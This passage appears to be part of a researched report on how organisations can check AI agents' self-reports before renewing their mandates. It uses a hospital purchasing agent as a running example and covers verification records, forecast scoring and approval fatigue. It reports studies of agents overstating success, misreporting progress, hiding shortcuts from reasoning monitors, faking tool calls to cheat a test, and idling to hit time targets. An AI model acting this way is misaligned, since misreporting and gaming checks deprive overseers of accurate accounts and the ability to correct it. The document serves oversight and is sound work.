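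The study compares reports with transcripts, so it cannot show whether an agent meant to deceive. An agent that falsely claims to have read 240 proofs may have lost track of its work, or may have learned in training that reviews end with such a sentence. The percentages also don't apply to agents' work in general, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The results are most relevant to long, tedious reviews, such as checking a quarter's invoices for six hospitals.

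### Reports from ordinary coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the source of the earlier case of the hung plugin, used real sessions from public software projects. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, one that the session's records contradicted or did not support. Of these 162 reports, 100 contained two or more.

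The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The hospital examples here are invented.

| Kind of claim | Share | Coding case | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place | The agent reports a saving on a contract that no hospital has used yet |
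| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 | The agent counts one refund twice |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others | The agent credits its negotiating for a price cut that every buyer received |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent cited a healthy test result that belonged to the previous version | The agent cites a price list for a different size of glove |

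The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can be of more than one kind. They may understate subtle errors, since every case depended on a user noticing something. In many cases the agent had done real work but claimed more than the work established, which makes the claim harder to dismiss at a glance.

Correcting a report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57 minutes). These times exclude the user's reading and thinking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some corrections also required more work, such as sending the finished changes to the right place.

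To find such claims automatically, the researchers built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It divides a report into claims, checks each against the records that came before the report, and returns a verdict with its evidence. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. On macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector reached 93.06% and the one-line request 80.42%.

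An 87% detection rate is far better than the 13.6% in the earlier calculation of renewal intervals, but it applies only to claims that appear in a report and can be confirmed or refuted from the records. The check would not detect a glove shortage that the agent left out of its report. The researchers also warn that the human labels may share errors with the detector, in which case the true rate would be lower.

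### Reports in the middle of a job

Many check-in reports describe unfinished work, so the director also needs to know whether an agent can tell how much it has completed. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, agents handled simulated customer-support cases for a telecoms company and had to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: needs information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or completed. The researchers determined the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

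GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly reported which stage they had reached at least 90% of the time before they acted and 87% to 89% of the time after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Among the models that did worst mid-task, including these two, most of the wrong mid-task reports gave a stage the agent had already passed, so the agent had done more than it reported.

Newer models tended to mislabel the end of a task instead. GPT-6 Astra's labels were all correct in the middle of a task, but only 48.1% were correct once the task was complete. These figures ignore a formatting fault that would have made all its labels invalid. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a similar weakness, and every wrong label the three models gave at completion named an earlier stage. They may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer had confirmed the solution, but the study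 does not establish this.

These agents understated their progress, while those in OverclaimBench overstated it. The director therefore cannot correct a self-report by subtracting a fixed percentage. If she assumes that every agent exaggerates, she may pay for work that is already finished.

Handing over a task can also change what an agent reports. When the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to completion. If the hospital agent asks the warehouse to return 300 boxes of faulty gloves, the agent might report the return as complete while the boxes are still on the shelf, so the director needs the warehouse's record that they were collected.

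### Why agents misreport

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of success. An evaluator who sees only the final report may rate a confident one above a candid one, much as Lang and colleagues' theory of deceptive inflation predicts. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so this training did not solve the problem for tasks that are possible but tedious, though it may have helped with impossible ones.

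In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's attempts during training. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

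An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the same training run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither version had safety training or was a finished product. It is still uncertain which parts of training produce the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

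*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning, where the model discloses its behaviour. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed about level. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning suppressed the mentions.

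### The effect of punishing bad news

The two experiments suggest different dangers for renewal. Højmark and colleagues' result implies that an agent may tell the director whatever it has learned reviewers reward. Google's result implies that training based on what a model discloses can stop the model from mentioning a problem without fixing it. Both results concern training, so the danger is greatest if the group or the agent's developer uses renewal decisions as training feedback. An agent that keeps notes on which reports won approval might adapt in a similar way, though neither experiment tested this.

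Suppose the group does give feedback. Let r be the penalty for a problem that the agent reports, h the penalty for one that it hides and a check finds, and q the chance that the check finds it. Reporting the problem costs the agent less on average only if

r < qh

If checks find one hidden problem in five, the penalty for hiding must be more than five times the penalty for reporting. The easiest way to meet this condition is to have no penalty for reporting.

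The director can still refuse renewal because the results are bad, but she should not use that refusal as a low score for the report that revealed them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends scoring the work and the accuracy of the report separately. It also warns against rewarding only the absence of false claims, because an agent could then score well by being vague or withdrawing true statements. Feedback should also credit progress that the records support. Even then, training against an imperfect detector may teach an agent to evade it.

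### How to build an independent record

The hospital group should capture records in two places. The first is between the agent and its tools, where a separate service can log each request and response before passing it on. OverclaimBench captured agents' commands and results this way, but Smyth and colleagues had to collect the sub-agents' records separately because different products stored them in different places. The group would have the same problem with a sub-agent that negotiates glove prices.

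The second place is the system where the effect occurs, such as the finance ledger or the warehouse database. A tool log can show that the agent ordered gloves, but only a delivery record can show that they arrived. The agent must not be able to write to either kind of record, so it needs its own credentials and the group needs a separate administrator. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

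Next, someone has to match the report's claims to the records. A checker first splits each sentence into claims about a particular item, amount and period. Ordinary software should do the counting and arithmetic, while a person or a model judges what the wording promises. OverclaimBench divided the job in this way: software identified the unread files, and a model decided whether the agent's report had disclosed the gap. Each claim then has one of four results:

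- The records support it.
- The records contradict it.
- The claim goes further than the evidence, as when a signed contract stands as proof of a saving.
- The records cannot settle it.

The evidence must concern the same item and period as the claim. The hospital group also has to decide which inferences it will accept. FaithDetector raised a false alarm over a claim that an installation had created a file. Such an installation normally creates one, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The group could accept a supplier's confirmation as proof of an order but not of a delivery.

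Checking each claim in an agent's report does not reveal what the report omits. The checker should therefore also list the largest commitments, failed orders and shortages from the records, and see whether the report includes them.

The finance department, or a service that answers to it, should write the summary for the director. Each line should include the agent's claim, the result of the check and a link to the underlying record. The agent may add comments but should not be able to edit the results.

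### One claim, step by step

Suppose the hospital agent reports that switching all six hospitals to a new syringe supplier saved $12,000 in February. That statement contains three claims: all six hospitals switched suppliers, the syringe bill fell by $12,000, and the switch caused the fall.

1. The order system shows that four hospitals bought from the new supplier and two from the old one. This contradicts the first claim.
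2. The finance ledger shows a syringe bill of $74,000, compared with $86,000 the previous February. The bill did fall by $12,000.
3. The invoices show where the difference came from. Last year the hospitals bought 10,750 boxes at $8.00. This year they bought 2,500 at $8.00 and 7,500 at the new price of $7.20. The lower price saved 7,500 × $0.80, or $6,000, and buying 750 fewer boxes accounts for the other $6,000.
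4. Stockroom scans show that the wards used as many syringes as before and took 750 boxes from spare stock. The hospitals will have to replace those boxes if they want their reserve back.

The finance department would tell the director that four of the six hospitals have moved and that the new price has saved $6,000. The only dollar figure in the agent's sentence was correct, so someone who checked only the total would have accepted the sentence. The agent can then explain why two hospitals have not moved. If it cites an objection from the nurses, someone can ask them.

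### Where records fall short

The first difficulty is that nobody can read every tool call from three months of work, so the group will have to check the most important claims and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and three are false. Checking 10 at random gives a 59% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking 20 gives 88%. The group should therefore check every claim that would change the director's decision, not just those in the sample.

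Records can also lack necessary context. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* started with 395 disputed claims but could not classify 56 of them, because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. Similarly, a hospital's ledger may show that a ward stopped ordering a cheaper dressing but not that the dressing irritated patients' skin.

Logs do not record some effects of an agent's actions. If the agent emails a supplier the group's order volumes, the log contains the email but not its effect on the next negotiation. A record that an agent opened a document also does not prove that the agent understood it. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about one in six of the defects for which they had read all the evidence. Some agents in the proof review restated a faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof, apparently because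 they recognised a familiar argument and did not check the one they were given.

A model that summarises the records may make the same mistakes as the agent. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge what each report disclosed, including reports by other Claude models. They repeated the judgement eight times for each incomplete run, and the verdict was unanimous in 91.1% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake each time. They also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 may pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. A model from another company would probably have somewhat different weaknesses, but the group should still have a person trace a few lines of every summary back to the original invoices or scans.

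### What only the agent can report

Records show what an agent did, but usually not why, or which alternatives it considered. For example, only the agent can report that it chose one of two equally cheap suppliers because the other's delivery promises seemed vague. It may also have noticed a risk it could not act on, or relied on an assumption that never appeared in an order.

Such statements are hard to verify, and even a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, there were signs in this activity that the model was aware of a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

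The agent's account still helps people decide what to check. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review. Reviewers could use the tool log to confirm which files it had opened and the agent's report to see which part of the work still needed review.

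## Plans and forecasts as a standard for the next review

The purchasing director can confirm from the ledger that the hospital agent's lasting savings are 1% after two months, but she needs something to compare that with to judge whether it is good. If she looks for a comparison only after seeing the result, she or the agent can pick one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

At each renewal, the group can ask the agent for commitments to compare with its later results. The agent writes a plan for the coming period, forecasts that can be checked against later figures, and conditions under which it will stop. The director can change any of these before she signs. The group then stores the text with the grant, where the agent can read it but not alter it. At the next renewal, the finance department fills in the actual figures and scores the forecasts before the agent comments on them.

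| Commitment | Entry for April to June | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Finish 12 pieces of work, including the late product trials, for $300,000 | Finance ledger and sign-offs from the wards |
| Forecast of savings | 60% chance that lasting price cuts reach 3% of spending by 30 June | Supplier invoices |
| Forecast of stock | Spare stock between 26 and 30 days' supply on 30 June | Stockroom scans |
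| Stopping condition | Start no more supplier changes if two wards run out of the same product in one week | Warehouse records |

Scientists use a similar method called preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that researchers who commit in advance to their hypotheses, methods and analyses have less room to adjust them later. The commitment is fully effective only if it can't be changed afterwards. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) is a pilot study of long-running agents. The researchers registered their thresholds before measuring anything but never finished the procedure for freezing the text, so they call their results exploratory.

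The ordering system should enforce the stopping condition, because an agent close to its target may interpret "run out" loosely. The scores should also come from records the agent cannot write to, since Smyth and colleagues found that agents often misdescribe unfinished work.

### Progress and spending at month four

Project managers use a method called *earned value*, which values completed work at its planned cost. Suppose the hospital agent's plan for the year consists of 48 pieces of work at $25,000 each, four a month. By the end of April it should have finished 16 pieces, worth $400,000, but it has finished 12, worth $300,000, and spent $450,000.

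Cost efficiency = $300,000 / $450,000 = 0.67

Schedule efficiency = $300,000 / $400,000 = 0.75

Projected total = $1.2 million × $450,000 / $300,000 = $1.8 million

Each piece has cost $37,500 instead of $25,000. At that price, 48 pieces would cost $1.8 million, against a budget of $1.2 million. At three pieces a month, the work would take 16 months instead of 12.

The projection assumes that the rest of the work will go like the first four months. If the overspending had a cause that will not recur, the remaining 36 pieces might cost the planned amount, for a total of $1.35 million. The agent has a reason to prefer this lower estimate, so the director should ask what has changed.

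The result also depends on what counts as finished. If the agent counted four half-finished trials as complete, its schedule efficiency would rise to 1.0 and its cost efficiency to 0.89. The wards should therefore sign off each piece, and unfinished pieces should earn no credit. Earned value still measures work, not savings. An agent could finish all 48 pieces on budget without lowering any prices, so the group also needs forecasts of results.

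### When a deviation calls for an early review

The group can do this arithmetic before a renewal date. Here is how the same project might have looked at the end of each month.

| Month | Completed work | Spending | Cost efficiency | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $75,000 | $80,000 | 0.94 | $1.28 million |
| February | $150,000 | $180,000 | 0.83 | $1.44 million |
| March | $225,000 | $300,000 | 0.75 | $1.60 million |
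| April | $300,000 | $450,000 | 0.67 | $1.80 million |

Suppose the grant has an event trigger that requires a renewal decision when the projected total exceeds $1.38 million, which is 15% over budget. The projected total passes that threshold at the end of February, when the agent has spent $180,000 and the scheduled renewal is still a month away.

Early figures are noisy. If one of January's three pieces had slipped into February, the projected total at the end of January would have been $1.92 million, and the trigger would have fired because of a delay of a few days. The group could wait until the agent has finished six pieces before relying on the projection. The group should also review results that are much better than the forecast, because a sudden 8% saving may mean that the agent is emptying the storerooms.

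*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to single actions, in a system for agents that play unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent writes a program that predicts what each move will do. If a prediction turns out wrong, Kepler cancels the rest of the agent's plan and shows it the counterexample. But if the program predicts nothing, Kepler labels the move "unverified" and lets it go ahead. The hospital group should instead treat a missing forecast as a reason to stop.

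### Scoring a probability

The agent gave a 60% chance that lasting price cuts would reach 3%. The *Brier score* for such a forecast is (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the agent really believes the chance is 60%. If it says so, it scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it expects 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it says 90% to impress the director, it expects 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, an agent that believes the chance is p expects a score of

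p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The agent's forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when c equals p. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast gives the best expected score, as it does here.

A single score is weak evidence, because the exaggerated 90% forecast scores better than the honest 60% whenever the event happens. The group would need about 40 independent forecasts before the expected gap between the two average scores is twice its standard error. It should therefore ask for many small forecasts, such as one for each contract, as well as the big one.

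An agent does best by reporting the probability it believes only if nothing but its score depends on the forecast. Suppose a higher forecast makes renewal more likely, and the agent acts as if moving its forecast from 0 to 100% were worth b points of score. If it believes the probability is p, its best forecast is p + b/2. With b at 0.4, an agent that believes 60% should forecast 80%. The director cannot remove this incentive, since she wants forecasts partly to help her decide on renewal. She can weaken it by basing the decision on the finance department's estimate and using the agent's forecasts mainly to judge how well it understands its work.

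Even a small reward for something other than accuracy can distort a model's forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used the Brier score to train a small model to state its chance of success at each step of a simulated household task. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The reward also included a small bonus for staying away from 0 and 100%, meant to keep the model from defaulting to those extremes. With the weights Hathidara used, a model that was 90% sure would get the most reward by saying about 79%.

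### How well models predict their own work

Without such training, models tend to be too confident of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models judge software repairs that agents wrote for 100 difficult tasks.

| Model | Average predicted success after seeing the repair | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
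| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, Claude's confidence fell in 97% of cases, but it fell about as much on successful repairs as on failed ones. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, the instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount and did not help it tell good repairs from bad.

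Feedback on past results helps some models decide which tasks to accept. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them. Every model remained overconfident after seeing its own failures, but several, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more contracts and earned more. Showing the hospital agent its past scores is therefore worth trying, but the group should check whether its forecasts improve.

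Models also underestimate the resources they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) paused five models at each turn of a task and asked them either to estimate a range for the resources still needed or to declare the task impossible. On all four kinds of task, every model's estimates were too low more often than too high. When a task was going to fail, models usually declared it impossible only in its last fifth. Stopping at that declaration still saved 28% to 64% of the computing on failed tasks, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

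One of the tasks, managing a simulated warehouse, resembles the hospital agent's job. On that task, the best model's range contained the true figure only half the time. A straight-line projection from spending so far often predicted total cost as well as the models' own estimates did, which supports leaving the earned-value calculation to the finance department. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that models systematically underestimated their computing use on 500 coding tasks, with a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual use.

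Forecasts of duration err in the other direction, and most are too long. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 was typically off by a factor of 2.6, GPT-6 Astra by 2.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.8. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) had earlier found estimates four to seven times too long. The median AgentTime task took these agents between 6 and 13 minutes, so the figures may not apply to a three-month plan. But since the errors differ in direction, the director should correct each kind of forecast using past errors of that kind.

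### Whether agents keep to their plans

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied heavily on an agent's plan when they reviewed its finished work. "I just look at the plan," one of them said. The developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and judged the output by how good the plan seemed.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether that is safe. Three models wrote plans and then worked one action at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as keeping to its plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between. The models kept to their plans in 12% to 25% of runs on software repairs, 22% to 27% on simulated household tasks, and 28% to 68% on two sets of web tasks. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four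 or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

These percentages are rough, because two people who checked a sample of the runs often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan. In the household tasks, the plan's quality, as judged by a model, was only weakly correlated with the agent's success, never above 0.19. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly delegated small tasks. Agents keep to short plans most often, so the shortcut probably worked better for those developers than it would for a director with a three-month plan.

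An agent that departs from its plan is not necessarily being deceptive. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents playing a game announced their next moves, and 44% of the announcements were false even when the rules did not permit lying. But comparing announcements with moves cannot show whether an agent lied or changed its mind. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 20,428 broken promises in similar games and found that the models mostly showed little awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking them. The director should first ask why the agent departed from its plan.

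### Four ways to defeat the standard

The agent can make its forecasts too easy. If it gives a 99% chance of saving at least $1,000, it will almost certainly get a near-perfect Brier score. It could also get a perfect score by predicting failure and then making no effort. The director should therefore choose the questions, and the finance department should make its own forecasts, so that the agent gets credit only for beating them. For ranges, Lin and colleagues' method gives a score of zero if the true figure falls outside the range. Otherwise, it subtracts the range's width, as a share of the true figure, from 1. If spare stock turns out to be 28 days' supply, a forecast of 26 to 30 days scores 0.86, while a forecast of 14 to 42 days scores zero. These remedies take staff time, and because wider ranges score lower, an unsure agent may give a narrower range than it believes.

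An agent can also pursue a target at the expense of the goal behind it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for a set time, and GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. They examined 49 of its punctual runs on practical tasks. Near the end, the agent was still doing useful work in 11 of them and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and slept until the time was up. The hospital agent could similarly reach 3% by letting stock run down. The group can pair each target with a measure of the most likely damage, such as days of spare stock, and check a few other, unannounced measures. This requires collecting more data, and the agent may reasonably object to a standard it could not plan for.

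Some plans ought to change. If flu cases surge in May, an agent that continues its glove trials to protect its score is doing harm. It should be able to propose a dated amendment at any time, and the original should be kept so that the finance department can score both. Amendments take up the director's time and let the agent lower its targets once it sees trouble coming, so any that change a forecast or a stopping condition should need her approval. Revising a plan also does not always improve the work. In Oota and colleagues' tests, all three models did better on household tasks when they revised their plans as they went than when they followed a fixed plan, but two of the three did worse on software repairs when they revised.

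A forecast can also fail because of events outside the agent's control. Suppose the agent forecasts a glove price of $6.10, the market price rises by 10%, and the hospitals pay $6.50. Adjusted for the market, the forecast would have been $6.71, so the agent did better than it forecast. The group can write such adjustments into the forecast beforehand and name the events that would cancel it, such as a major supplier's bankruptcy. To do this, the group needs a reliable price index, and someone other than the agent has to rule on the exceptions, since the agent could use them as excuses. The director still has to decide whether to renew, because the project may no longer be worth its cost even if the agent is not at fault.

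## Why people approve without looking

Forecasts, records and a well-built report help only if the purchasing director reads them before she signs. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests repeat. It has been measured best in people who supervise coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a mandate comes up for renewal.

### One dangerous command in each session

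The 13.6% detection rate used earlier to calculate renewal intervals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

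The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow from these two counts.

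| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had caught 13.6% of the commands that auto mode missed, they would have stopped about 16 more. They probably added fewer because some commands were hard for both to recognise.

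The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 refusals may have been luck. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through fifty prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

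The 89% figure has limits too. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation wears people out but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

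Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but a high approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer who rejects exactly those requests still approves 99%.

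Let b be the share of requests that are bad, p the detection probability, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses anyway. The approval rate is then

A = 1 − bp − (1 − b)f

With b at 1%, very different reviewers can have almost the same approval rate.

| Reviewer | Bad requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only bad requests | 100% | 0% | 99% |
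| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads everything and also refuses some harmless requests | 100% | 2.0% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 3% | 3.0% | 97% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 2.9% | 97% |

Researchers can tell these reviewers apart by planting commands they know are bad. The share of these commands that is refused measures p directly. With 1,053 planted commands, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

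The same arithmetic applies to renewals. If the hospital agent has a 10% chance of being off course at each renewal, independently of the others, a perfect reviewer would still approve eleven in a row 31% of the time. We therefore can't tell from eleven approvals whether the director is still reading.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

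In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A user who opened every script would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. People therefore stop paying attention partly because the prompts tell them too little. If the hospital agent asked the director to approve "supplier change 47", she could study the request and still not know what she was approving.

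### Refusing plans and refusing commands

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions, so they evidently do not approve everything it shows them.

One likely reason is that a plan contains more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line command. A plan also tends to come up once per task rather than dozens of times. The user can respond to a plan by saying what she would prefer, whereas with a command she can usually only allow it or hold up the work.

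This suggests a renewal request should resemble a plan. The director is more likely to object to "renegotiate glove prices and move two hospitals to a new syringe supplier, for $300,000" than to a button marked "Renew".

It is not direct evidence about renewal, though. Nobody planted bad plans among the good ones, so neither the 39% nor the 97% measures how well users detect bad plans. A user may reject a plan because she wants the steps in another order, yet overlook the step that deletes the wrong records. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because the work has not started, whereas refusing renewal in September could leave the hospital group with half-finished changes of supplier. The director may also be judging a mandate that her predecessor granted.

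*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests supervision by plan more directly. The study compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took problematic actions less often when people supervised it through plans, but these people were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

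### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets the increase in automatic approval as a change in how these users supervise, from approving each action to watching the work.

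A less favourable reading is that experienced users look less, and that their extra interruptions do not make up for it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, they "don't intervene much more often". Some of the increase may also come from how Anthropic counts interruptions. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a request, but once she turns requests off, she has to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approving each action. Interruptions also do not always reflect careful monitoring. The second most common reason for them, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

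*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports the less favourable reading. Greater autonomy for agents was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested. It was not associated with the use of safeguards in any of 110 combinations. The survey therefore found no sign that experienced supervisors swap one kind of care for another. If they did, those who gave more autonomy should have used more safeguards or looked harder at the requests that remained.

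Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who reported none (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are less reliable than the vendor's record of what testers did.

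*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Approving many requests is therefore not proof that a person trusts the agent. If the hospital agent's software treated the director's approvals as evidence of trust and asked her less often, it could be giving the agent more freedom because she was tired.

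The two readings may describe attention to different things. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Experienced users may be watching the direction of the work while paying little attention to individual steps. That would be mildly encouraging for renewals, which are mainly about direction. But the hospital group may need months to see that it has become dependent on one manufacturer, while a developer can often see within minutes that an agent has misunderstood.

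### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives an example from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In one case, the agent asks to run `npm run analyze`, which it describes as a tool already set up in the project. Players approved the request 64.7% of the time, even though the history just above it shows that the script will also send data to an outside server.

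Three commands in the game hid harmful contents behind a familiar name. Players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code. The contrary evidence was on the screen, but players apparently went by the name. The game is not a formal study, and nobody played a version without the agent's reassuring description, so time pressure may account for some of the errors.

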